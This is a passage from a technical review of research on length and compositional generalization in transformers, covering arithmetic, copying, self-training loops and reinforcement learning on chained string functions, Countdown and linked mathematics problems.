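In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of computation they saw in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. The model was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Neither training on written steps nor training for far longer helped.

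"Faith and Fate: Limits of Transformers on Compositionality" tests whether models solve problems by matching pieces of computation seen in training. It breaks each problem into a graph of small operations. For 7 × 49, the steps include multiplying 7 × 9 to get 63, carrying the 6, and adding it to 7 × 4 = 28. The paper then counts how often each intermediate result, with all the steps leading to it, appeared in training. These results and steps were much more common in problems the model got right than in those it got wrong. For four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the written steps.

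That last figure is good evidence that the written steps often did not produce the answer. The fragment counts are weaker evidence, because fragments that are common in training may also be easier to compute. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the model's internal activity, so they could not check how it reached its answers.

They also argued that transformers may be inherently limited on long problems. Their argument is essentially the pⁿ calculation from the previous section, with a small chance of recovering from a mistake added. It applies to any imperfect method and puts no limit on how reliable each step can become.

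Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, later defined "pattern matching" precisely. Two fragments are interchangeable if swapping one for the other in otherwise identical training examples never changes the answer. A model that relies only on such swaps can solve a new problem only if a chain of swaps connects it to one in the training data. In experiments with random lookup tables over 50 symbols, accuracy on new problems was higher when more training examples supported the swaps. On problems that no chain could reach, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long the model trained.

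These swaps never change the length of a problem, so no series of them can turn a five-digit sum into a twenty-digit one. Transformers that add numbers several times longer than any in their training must therefore be doing something other than matching fragments. Chang and colleagues list two other ways to generalize, and one of them, "shared-operator" generalization, sounds a lot like applying one addition rule to every column. Still, matching fragments may well explain why GPT-3 failed at multiplication.

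### Multiplication as a local rule

Multiplication need not be difficult to extend to longer numbers. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) arranges two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell contains the product of one bit from each number. At every step, the values move diagonally toward the first column, where each cell adds up the values for one binary place. The cell keeps the remainder after dividing its total by two and carries the rest to the next cell. Each update depends only on a cell and its immediate neighbors.

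Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to apply a step-by-step multiplication rule on a grid, using numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error in tests, which used 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. Transformers and Mamba, another kind of sequence model, also learned to predict single steps perfectly from the same grid, but failed when they had to apply their own predictions repeatedly. Wei attributes the transformer's failure to attention, whose weights change as the grid grows. The successful network also rounds its values to whole numbers after every step, which removes small errors before they build up.

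*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports similar length generalization in small non-transformer controllers. They learned addition from 25 to 75 recorded operations on numbers of at most three digits. Controllers from many training configurations then passed tests on numbers of up to 5,000 digits, which can take about 50 million steps.

In both studies, the researchers chose the procedure and showed the network correct intermediate steps. The results show that a network can learn a local rule exactly enough to repeat it almost indefinitely. They provide little evidence about whether a language model would discover the procedure from questions and answers.

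### Predicting which tasks generalize

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tried to predict from the task alone whether a transformer would generalize to longer inputs. They used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A RASP program can change each token separately or combine information from earlier tokens as attention does, but it cannot contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In their restricted version, RASP-L, a program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it cannot, for example, divide a position by two to find the middle of the input.

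"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer will probably generalize in length if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rules out shorter programs that work only on short inputs. One example is copying a list in which every symbol is different, such as "c a d b". After writing "a", the model can find the "a" in the original list and write the symbol that follows it. This single lookup works for a list of any length. Models trained on such lists of up to 40 symbols copied lists of 50 perfectly.

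If the list contains only two symbols, as in "a b a a b", the model finds three a's in the original after writing a, and different symbols follow them. To choose the right one, it has to know how far it has copied and find the same place in the original, which takes the kind of position arithmetic that RASP-L does not allow. Models failed to copy longer lists of this type. Ordinary addition has the same difficulty, and index hints remove it by letting the model search for a label instead of a position.

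The paper acknowledges that the conjecture does not predict how far a model will generalize, and that finding the shortest program that fits the training data is probably infeasible. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program means a transformer will learn the task easily, since a large network with random initial weights mixes many computations and may not single out the useful one.

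In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture. They define a "limit transformer", an idealized model with fixed precision that accepts inputs of any length and can use position only to look a limited distance back or to follow a repeating pattern. They model training as choosing, for each n, almost the simplest transformer that makes no mistakes on inputs of length up to n/2. If a limit transformer can perform the task, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on every input up to length n.

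The proof works because these restrictions leave only a finite number of possible procedures. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and once training reaches the longest of those lengths, only correct procedures remain.

They also prove that no limit transformer with these restrictions can copy arbitrary strings or add n-digit numbers. If an input is split in half, the amount of information from the first half that can affect calculations in the second grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Copying a random string of N bits requires all N of them. Going from a thousand bits to a million multiplies the information needed by a thousand but only doubles the logarithm, so beyond some length too little information gets through to copy the string.

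Writing limit transformers by hand is difficult, so Huang and colleagues use a simpler language, C-RASP, whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. Any task with a C-RASP program has a limit transformer. The researchers trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. On 17 tests of recognizing strings that follow a simple rule, models generalized on the 13 for which a C-RASP program exists and failed on the other four, including parity. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle compute all the tasks in the earlier RASP-L experiments, so what they can represent at a fixed length does not explain why they generalize on some tasks and not others.

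The theorem assumes perfect performance on shorter inputs and an idealized preference for simple models. It covers models with learned absolute position encodings or no position encodings, but not models with the rotary encodings that most current language models use. A model may still generalize from one particular length to another when the theorem's conditions are not met.

It also does not give the training length needed. Izzo and colleagues derived the first bounds. For a one-layer limit transformer with limited precision, the sufficient training length N grows at most in proportion to

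max{ 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε² }.

Here p is the precision in bits, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and L measures the size of the weights. Δ is the length of the repeating position pattern, τ is how far back the model uses exact positions, |Σ| is the number of possible tokens, and ε is the allowed error. A trained model that matches the correct one on every input up to length N also approximately matches it on every longer input.

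The main idea is to replace a long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect on the model's output. If the output depends on the proportion of each token, it will be much the same for a thousand-token string and a million-token string that are both 30% a's. Correct behavior on the short string then carries over to the long one. The short string has to be longer when there are more kinds of token or longer position patterns, because there are more proportions to preserve.

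The bound is more useful for showing what makes a task demanding than for choosing a training length. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the second term by 64. With a vocabulary of only ten tokens, an allowed error of 0.1 and every other quantity set to 1, that term is 100 million, far above the lengths at which models generalize in experiments. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program. For a version with finite precision, the bounds are exponential in general but polynomial when length is measured on a compressed form of the string.

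### Differences between runs

A model's accuracy on short problems is a poor guide to its accuracy on long ones. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained their best addition model ten times on the same data in the same order, with different random starting weights. All ten models were perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely. Changing only the order of the training data could also have a large effect, and accuracy on long sums rose and fell during a single run. Anil and colleagues found similar differences between fine-tuned models that varied only in settings such as the learning rate.

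Several procedures can fit all the short training examples, and small chance differences in training can determine which one a model learns. It therefore matters whether researchers report their best run or a typical one. The 100-digit result is the best of ten runs, so it shows what training can produce, not what it usually produces. Cho's 200-digit result is a median, which is stronger evidence, but Cho and colleagues chose which version of the model to test in each run by its performance on separate 200-digit sums. Someone who had only short sums could not have made that choice.

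### From small models to fine-tuned language models

Most of the successes above come from small models trained from scratch. These models start with random weights, so training must construct any general method they use rather than select an existing one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training on short examples can construct a procedure that works on longer ones, at least when researchers provide a helpful format.

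The methods do not transfer easily to language models. Position coupling requires someone to decide which tokens belong together, and a language model has already learned a different position encoding. These experiments also give every digit its own token, whereas language models may group several digits into one token. Larger networks are not necessarily better at long sums. In Cho's experiments, models with one to five layers did about equally well on them and the six-layer model did slightly worse, perhaps because it had more capacity to learn shortcuts.

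The LaMDA and GPT-3 experiments are the main evidence about fine-tuned language models, and both showed little generalization. They tested older models and used few of the aids that make addition work in small models, so they do not show that fine-tuning a current model would also fail. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) mainly train models on related tasks together, but they also fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter language model on reversed addition. The model could barely do the task before fine-tuning, and versions with more pre-training generalized to longer sums afterward.

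## Length reach acquired from other tasks, pre-training and self-generated data

A model can learn to solve long problems without labelled examples of that length. This ability may come from training on a related task with longer inputs, or from pre-training. The model can also train on its own answers to slightly longer problems, then repeat the process with even longer ones.

### Long examples of a related task

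Cai and colleagues trained small transformers on two or three tasks at once. They used short examples of the task they wanted to extend and made the examples of the other tasks twice as long.

| Task with short examples | Tasks with long examples |
|---|---|
| Reversed addition, up to 16 digits | Adding columns without carrying, and marking where carries occur, up to 32 digits |
| Reversed addition, up to 16 digits | Reversed subtraction, up to 32 digits |
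| Reversed addition, up to 8 digits | Multiplying by a three-digit number with written steps, up to 16 digits |
| Copying a string, up to 16 characters | Finding the characters that follow repeated fragments of a string, up to 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and switching upper and lower case, up to 16 characters | Reversing alone, and switching case alone, up to 32 characters |
| Tracing a search through a maze, dead ends included, up to 32 squares | Finding the shortest path, up to 64 squares |

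Models trained only on the short task failed beyond its trained length. When they also trained on the longer tasks, they could often do the short task at lengths up to about those of the longer ones. In the better runs, models that had only seen reversed sums of up to 16 digits could add numbers of up to 32 digits. Accuracy stayed low past 32 digits, which none of the tasks had covered.

Addition did not improve on longer sums when the longer task had the same layout but only asked for a copy of the first number, so seeing longer inputs was not enough. Unlike copying, subtraction and addition without carries require the model to find the two digits of each column, which is where addition models tend to go wrong on long sums. The models may therefore have learned how to line up the columns from those longer tasks.

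The effect was unreliable. Results differed widely when Cai and colleagues trained each combination on the same data from five sets of random starting weights. Within a single run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell while accuracy on shorter sums stayed high. Transfer worked best when neither task's trained length was more than about twice the other's.

### Shared attention heads

Attention in a transformer is divided into heads, each with its own way of weighting earlier tokens. Cai and colleagues tested which of their models' 36 heads each task depended on by replacing the output of one head at a time with its average and measuring how much accuracy fell. They then compared the tasks' maps of important heads at different points in training.

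The maps of two related tasks were usually more alike when performance on the short task was close to performance on the long one. The control pair, addition and copying the first number, showed no such relationship. A simpler measure, a direct comparison of attention weights, correlated with transfer in the arithmetic tasks but not in the string tasks.

Replacing a head's output shows whether a task depends on that head. But the link between shared heads and transfer is only a correlation, and Cai and colleagues did not test whether transfer would disappear if two tasks were forced to use separate heads.

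### What pre-training contributes

Pre-training on ordinary text can help a model generalize to greater lengths, as training on a longer task can. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model SmolLM-360M saved between pre-training steps 160,000 and 2.56 million. Versions with more pre-training generalized further on both reversed addition and mazes. The maze result is more surprising because the symbols for the squares were new to the model, so it could not have seen mazes in this format before.

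All the versions had the same fine-tuning, so the difference in reach must come from pre-training. Fine-tuning on short examples may still have built the procedure for reversed addition, which the model could barely do when prompted without fine-tuning. But the extra reach suggests that fine-tuning also reused something the model already had. The experiment does not identify what that was, but it could be a set of useful attention heads, or just starting weights from which fine-tuning finds a general solution more easily.

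The reused parts are easier to identify for copying. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) compared copying a string forwards with copying it backwards. Copying forwards can use the same induction heads as index hints. These heads read the token after a match, while copying backwards needs heads that read the token before it. Pretrained models were better at copying forwards, and their induction heads were stronger than the heads needed for copying backwards.

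Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens. Afterwards, the model could copy strings of distinct symbols perfectly in both directions on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. Training on backward copying seems to have strengthened the heads that read the preceding token, since they already mattered for backward copying before fine-tuning. Disabling those heads reduced accuracy to zero, while disabling the induction heads made no difference.

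However, pre-training did not remove the limits described by the theory of length generalization. The fine-tuned model lost accuracy on longer inputs when the strings contained repeated symbols, a task for which no C-RASP program exists. Larger pretrained models made a related mistake when copying meaningless Latin-style passages of about 500 tokens. Nearly all their errors began just after a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the passage.

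### Training on the model's own answers

Transfer needs long examples of some related task. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, did without these and used a loop:

1. Train a model on labelled problems up to a certain length.
2. Have it answer new problems that are slightly longer, usually by one digit or step.
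3. Discard answers that are probably wrong, without looking up the correct ones.
4. Train the model further on the labelled problems and all the answers kept so far, taking half the examples from the newest set.
5. Increase the length and return to step 2.

Step 3 can use two filters, a length filter and a majority vote. The length filter removes answers much shorter than the longest one in the same batch, because wrong answers to longer problems often leave out digits or steps. The majority vote uses several models trained with different random seeds and keeps an answer only if most of them agree on it. When five models multiplied five-digit by six-digit numbers, they were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that at least four of them agreed on were right.

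| Task | Longest labelled problems | Length reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | About 75 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and vote |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Vote |

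The last three tasks needed the filters. Without a filter, performance on ordinary addition began to fall after a few rounds, and multiplication reached only 13.7% on six-digit by six-digit problems after seven rounds. In the mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checked whether each move was allowed.

The vote depends on the models making different mistakes. When all five trained on the same set of self-generated answers, they did worse on longer problems than when each trained on its own set. More data did not replace the vote, since a single model trained on five times as many unfiltered answers did worse than one trained on the usual number.

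Lee and colleagues also ran the loop on reversed addition with pretrained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. These models generalized further in each round and reached long sums in fewer rounds than the usual 14-million-parameter model, which started from random weights. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one.

The loop can also increase problem length by larger steps in later rounds. On multiplication, a faster schedule reached ten-digit by ten-digit problems in 19 rounds instead of 41. For copying and reversed addition, the faster schedule added every length at which the model was already more than 99% accurate. Measuring that accuracy requires test problems with known answers, so this version uses some information about correct answers at the longer lengths.

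### How label errors snowball

If a model trains on its own labels for 20-digit sums and some are wrong, it will probably do worse on the 21-digit sums it has to label next. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". In their reversed addition experiments, accuracy on the next length was usually lower than the accuracy of the labels the model had just trained on.

Even small losses in accuracy would add up. Going from 16 to 100 digits one digit at a time takes 84 rounds. If each round kept 99% of the previous round's accuracy, the model would finish at 0.99⁸⁴, or about 43%. To finish at 99%, it could lose only about 0.012% per round. This assumes that every error is passed on in full, but training can average out some errors.

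How much wrong labels harm the model depends on the kind of error. In one test, Lee and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the newest labels with random numbers of the right length, and the model still performed well. At the same level of label accuracy, the model's own errors did more damage than random ones. The model's own errors tend to follow patterns, such as a digit that is off by one or missing near the end of the answer, and a model can learn these patterns and repeat them on new problems. Random numbers contain no consistent wrong rule for it to learn.

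The models also memorized their mistakes. A model's accuracy on 19-digit sums it had mislabelled fell further in later rounds, although the model could still generalize to longer sums. When the researchers added artificial errors, models tolerated more of them after 20 rounds than after five. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another risk of training on self-generated data, which is that a model's outputs can become less varied even while more of them are correct.

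### What repeated rounds build

The loop's labelled examples stop at 16 digits, but each round trains the model on its own answers to longer sums. By the time it adds 100-digit numbers, it has already trained on sums almost that long, so this result shows generalization only slightly beyond the trained length. Cho and colleagues' models, by contrast, went from 30 digits to 200 in one step.

The small models learn some way of adding in the initial training, and the later rounds seem mostly to extend it. On reversed addition, the number of digits a model could handle beyond its trained length grew from round to round, which would be hard to explain if it were learning each new length separately.

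The models could also apply the carry rule to harder sums than the ones they practiced on. Lee and colleagues tested them on long chains of carries, which were very rare in the self-generated data. After self-training on sums of up to 19 digits, a model was nearly perfect on reversed sums with 20 carries in a row. On ordinary addition, accuracy on such sums was 80%.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that separates the rule for a single step from the ability to find that step's inputs. The task is to start with a value, apply a long list of actions to it and write down the result of each. At every step, a one-layer transformer has to find the current value and the next action in everything written so far. The researchers first train the feed-forward part of the network, which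 processes the information that attention has gathered, to apply one action. They then freeze that part and train only attention.

How far attention generalizes depends on the actions. If they are rotations of a six-position dial, only one action turns a given value into another, so attending to the wrong action gives a wrong answer and training corrects it. If they are rearrangements of five items, many actions move the second item to fourth place. Attending to the wrong one can still give the right answer, so training does less to concentrate the model's attention on the right one. Attention to the wrong actions does little harm when the list of actions is short, but it grows as the list gets longer.

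Self-training helps because doubling the length at most doubles the share of stray attention. If that share is 1%, it rises to no more than 2%, which is small enough for the model to label the longer problems correctly. Training on those labels reduces the share, so the length can double again. The proof shows that this continues up to the longest problem in the paper's setup.

Experiments showed the same pattern. After training on lists of five actions, models solved dial problems with 160 actions almost perfectly but did much worse on the rearrangements. Self-training at 10, 20 and 40 actions raised the rearrangement model to about the dial model's level at 160. In the proof, self-training clearly extends an existing procedure, since the rule for each step never changes. But the researchers kept the rule fixed by freezing part of the network, so the proof does not show that ordinary self-training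 works this way.

### Self-training in language models

Gains are smaller when the starting model is less reliable. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model judged each of its own answers several times, and the researchers trained it to prefer the answers it accepted to those it rejected. They trained it on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight.

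On puzzles with six to eight people, self-training raised accuracy from 10.3% to 17.5%. Training with correct judgments raised it only to 21.4%, so better labels alone would not have fixed the low accuracy. The untrained model solved only 62% of the smallest puzzles, whereas Lee's loop on addition starts from nearly perfect answers. Across all sizes, self-training in several stages of increasing difficulty raised accuracy from 31.0% to 44.8%, while the best training with correct judgments reached 53.3%.

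A 12-billion-parameter model that revised its answers after giving itself feedback came much closer, with 52.8% against 53.6%. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training may bring out abilities a model already has, but that it did not reliably teach the model to solve much harder problems. This favors the explanation that self-training selects or strengthens existing abilities.

Gains in length are clearer in planning tasks. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on selected outputs of earlier versions often found longer plans in block-stacking and box-pushing puzzles. In the block-stacking puzzles, selecting the outputs improved performance by 94% while using a fraction of the training data.

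### Labels assembled from shorter answers

Researchers can label a longer problem by combining answers to its parts, instead of asking the model to answer it directly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. This works only if no carry crosses the join, so a filter removes sums where one does. A small model that started with labelled sums of 3 to 7 digits reached 23 digits in eight rounds. Direct self-training on the same schedule made little or no progress, perhaps because each round added two digits instead of one.

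The filter removed every sum with a carry across the join, yet the model could solve such sums in tests. It had seen carries inside the blocks and could apply them in a new place. It did worse when the answers themselves had to be of a new kind, as in the task of finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six ones, but the composed label is four, the longer of the two original runs. Filtering out such cases leaves no examples of runs that grow across a join. When a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either part, accuracy was close to zero.

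Shin and colleagues also taught a language model, Qwen3.5-2B, 119 separate commands for processing text, then trained it on composed labels for chains of two, three and four commands. It improved on chains of five and six as well. Across all these chain lengths, accuracy averaged 88% when every command had appeared in the training chains, but 46% when none had, even though the model had practiced each command on its own.

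Imperfect composed labels can still make reinforcement learning possible. On the string-transformation task of Yuan and colleagues, a small model never produced a correct chain of five functions, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. Shin and colleagues first trained the model for 24 updates on composed labels, 77% of which were correct, and reinforcement learning then steadily improved its accuracy.

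## Reinforcement learning on shallow compositions, tested on deeper ones

Yuan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained a model to combine two string-transformation functions, then tested it on combinations of up to eight. Other researchers have run similar experiments with arithmetic puzzles, school mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning on short combinations usually helps with longer ones, but accuracy falls quickly as the combinations get longer. Training on the skills separately often does not help.

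### Single functions first, then pairs

The string task has 25 Python functions. One removes vowels, another doubles every character, and another alternates lower and upper case. Applied in that order, they turn "htoek" into "htk", then "hhttkk", then "hHtTkK". Each function has a meaningless name such as func_16, so a model cannot guess what the function does from its name.

Yuan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, they gave the model the definition of one function at a time and had it work out the function's effect on strings of 3 to 10 characters. They kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 resulting examples. Without the definitions, the model had to memorize what each function does.

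The second stage was reinforcement learning on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), without the functions' definitions. The model received a reward only if the final string was correct. The researchers split the functions into two groups and made the training pairs from only one group. All the test problems used the other group, whose functions the model had learned one at a time but had not combined during reinforcement learning, so memorizing the training pairs would not have helped.

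### Accuracy from two functions to six

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about 5% of chains of three functions and 1% of chains of four. Training on pairs raised these figures to about 30% and 15%. A mixture of pairs and single functions worked about as well as pairs alone. The last two columns of the table give the expected accuracy if each step were independently correct 90% or 80% of the time.

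| Functions in the chain | After reinforcement learning on single functions | After reinforcement learning that included pairs | Predicted at 90% per step | Predicted at 80% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 25% | 64% | 81% | 64% |
| 3 | Near zero | 27–30% | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | Near zero | About 15% | 66% | 41% |
| 5 | Near zero | About 5% | 59% | 33% |
| 6 | Near zero | 2% or less | 53% | 26% |

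Reinforcement learning on single functions did raise accuracy on those functions, to about 90%, but more reliable steps were not enough for longer chains.

Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs also failed. The model scored only 15% on pairs of the held-out functions, so it had not learned to combine even two functions, and its low score on chains of three is not mainly a problem of length. This may be because some functions leave certain strings unchanged, so a model can skip a function and still get the right answer. Unlike reinforcement learning, rejection fine-tuning does not train on failed answers, which could discourage this shortcut.

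### Why accuracy falls so fast

Each function after the second cut accuracy by about half or more, a much steeper decline than independent errors would produce. The 64% score on pairs implies 80% accuracy per step, so independent errors would cut accuracy by only a fifth with each added function.

Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the answers to chains of three functions by type of error. Before training on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for example by applying one function and stopping. More than a third misread how the functions fit together. Reinforcement learning on single functions and rejection fine-tuning on pairs left this pattern much the same. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the composition. The trained model solved 28% of the problems, and in 55% it followed the right structure but made a mistake inside one of the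 functions.

If both figures are shares of all answers, the model followed the structure about 83% of the time and reached the right answer in a third of those cases. If the three steps were equally reliable, each would be about 70% accurate. The model was therefore worse at applying a function inside a chain than on its own.

One likely cause of the decline with depth is that inputs get longer, since several functions lengthen the string. For example, a ten-character string has 40 characters after one function doubles every character and another appends the string's mirror image. The third function then receives a string four times as long as any in the first stage of training. In the version of the task by Shin and colleagues, 11 of the 21 functions keep the string's length unchanged, so depth can be varied without changing length.

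Other functions make long chains easier than they look. Reversing the order of the words does nothing to a string with only one word, so a chain of five functions might change the string only four times. Shin and colleagues removed duplicates and functions that rarely change the input. With such functions left in, the scores at depths five and six may overstate the model's ability.

The model could often follow a chain of three functions, so it learned more than a routine for exactly two, but it did not learn a rule that works equally well at every depth. Its reasoning could be untidy even when its answer was correct. On the "htoek" problem, the trained model removed the vowels, then doubled the characters of the original string instead of the shortened one, and reworked the calculation several times before giving the right answer. The error analysis covers only chains of three, so it doesn't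 show whether the model failed on longer chains because it lost track of the structure, made more mistakes within functions, or both.

Yuan and colleagues describe the result as a new skill, and by the definitions used here it could be construction. But reinforcement learning on pairs may instead have partly restored an ability the model already had. Llama's pre-training data almost certainly included code with one function call inside another, and fine-tuning on 116,000 single-function answers may then have taught the model to stop after one function. A good test would be to give the original model chains of three functions with the definitions visible. In a similar experiment with arithmetic, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning extended composition only when the supervised data already contained some.

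### From strings to Countdown

Practice at combining string functions also helped with Countdown, the puzzle of reaching a target by combining given numbers. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on single string functions and the basics of Countdown, after which it solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, while reinforcement learning that included pairs of them raised it to 35%. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on pairs solved about 6%, and the other two models solved almost none.

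None of these models practiced Countdown during reinforcement learning, so the gain must come from something the two tasks share. The models still needed knowledge of the puzzle, because a model with the same string training but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely. The gain could come from the ability to use one result in the next calculation, as the researchers believe, or from a simpler habit of continuing until every part of the problem has been used. Training on single-function problems would teach neither, because those problems have only one part.

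### Longer puzzles and new solution shapes

Park and colleagues classify this kind of test as length generalization because a chain of five functions repeats the same operation as a chain of two, passing each result to the next function. They use "compositional generalization" only for solutions that combine known operations in a new arrangement without making the problem longer.

They separated the two in Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree, with the last operation at the top. They treated (A + B) + C and C + (A + B) as the same pattern because the calculation is the same. They also chose the patterns before the numbers. Random generation produces a sum of four numbers in 120 equivalent ways but A / (B − C/D) in only one, so ordinary Countdown data is mostly easy additions.

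To test length generalization, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. The trained models scored 94–98% on puzzles with four numbers. They solved 68–75% of puzzles with five numbers at least once in 32 attempts, and 41–45% of those with six.

To test new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C from the training data, along with every four-number pattern that extends it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use these patterns anyway, starting with the three-number version. The untrained model could already write expressions of this form, but very rarely did on the puzzles that needed them. This looks like selection, since training taught the model when to use a pattern it could already produce. Park and colleagues say their results fit either explanation.

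The shape of a solution also affected how reliably the models could produce it. The next table gives the share of the models' answers of each shape that were correct, for four-number puzzles whose last operation is division.

| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) / (C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | (A − B/C) / D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
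| Right-heavy | A / (B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Left-heavy and right-heavy trees are both three operations deep, so they can be compared fairly with each other, but balanced trees are only two deep. Park and colleagues suggest that right-heavy expressions are harder because the model has to write "A /" before it has written the complicated part that follows. The difference between the two shapes is large in the smallest model but only one to three points in the others. For subtraction, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was slightly better on right-heavy expressions (86%) than on left-heavy ones (84%).

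The researchers looked for the same pattern in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checked proofs. Right-heavy proofs, in which the second of two subproofs is longer, made up 35% of its supervised data but only 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. The developers did not release the version from before reinforcement learning, so the researchers could not rule out that the shift happened during supervised fine-tuning.

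### Linked mathematics problems

The same approach works with ordinary mathematics problems, which are less artificial than string functions and Countdown. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) links two problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. In the paper's example, the first problem defines X as the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, so X is 7. Y is then defined as 6 less than X, and the second problem uses Y in place of the number 1. The second problem's correct answer doesn't change, so the researchers don't need new answers to check against.

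They linked problems because many single problems had become too easy to train on. After about 50 steps of reinforcement learning on 12,000 school mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved more than half of the problems every time it tried them, so those problems gave GRPO no training signal. Linking two easy problems makes a harder one, which the model fails on some attempts.

The researchers trained four Qwen3 models on linked pairs of problems and tested them on chains of three. They compared the results with those from reinforcement learning on the original single problems.

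| Model | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Models trained on single problems could already solve many of these chains, whereas Yuan's model trained on single functions solved almost none. The Qwen3 models had probably seen much multi-step mathematics in pre-training. Reinforcement learning therefore seems more likely to have strengthened or selected existing skills than to have constructed new ones. The test chains also use the same kind of linking sentence as the training pairs, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

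Training on linked pairs also helped with ordinary problems, so familiarity with the format cannot be the whole explanation. With 12,000 training problems in each case, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% across six standard benchmarks after training on linked pairs and 28.1% after training on single problems. It averaged 24.8% after training on the same pairs placed side by side without a link, and 28.0% when the answer to the first problem was supplied during training. The benefit seems to come from having to work out the first answer and then use it.

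Training only on chains of three gave 29.8%, slightly less than training on pairs. The best result, 36.4%, came from training on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three, though this schedule also involved more training.

### When practice on separate skills carries over

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training on separate operations with training on sequences of them. The tasks involve data structures, such as lists and search trees, which programs use to store information. A separate-skill problem requires one operation, such as inserting 4 into a list. A composed problem might start with [1, 2, 3] and require the model to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Positions start from zero, so the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3].

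Versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct were trained on each type of problem for the same number of steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths up to 30. Length means the number of operations for composed problems and the size of the structure for separate-skill problems.

Training on composed problems improved both types. Training on separate operations improved those operations, but it helped only a little on sequences that repeated a single operation and hardly at all on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. The gap was largest for segment trees, where the model must calculate several branches and then merge the results. All the models were nearly perfect on the individual steps, but the one trained on separate steps soon fell to almost zero on whole trees. Training on whole trees helped a lot, but accuracy still fell sharply as the trees grew.

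A composed problem contains many operations, so the composed-task models got more practice at each operation in the same number of training steps. That could explain some of their advantage, but not their advantage on segment trees, where accuracy on the individual steps was already close to perfect.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose a model makes a mistake on a fraction ε of the separate practice problems. He and colleagues prove that its probability of failing a sequence of T steps satisfies

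P(failure) ≤ C · ε.

The factor C measures how well the practice problems cover the situations that arise in a sequence. Each situation has a ratio equal to its total probability over all T steps of an error-free sequence divided by its frequency in practice. C is the largest of these ratios. It is at least T, and it equals T only if practice contains every situation in the same proportions as the sequences do.

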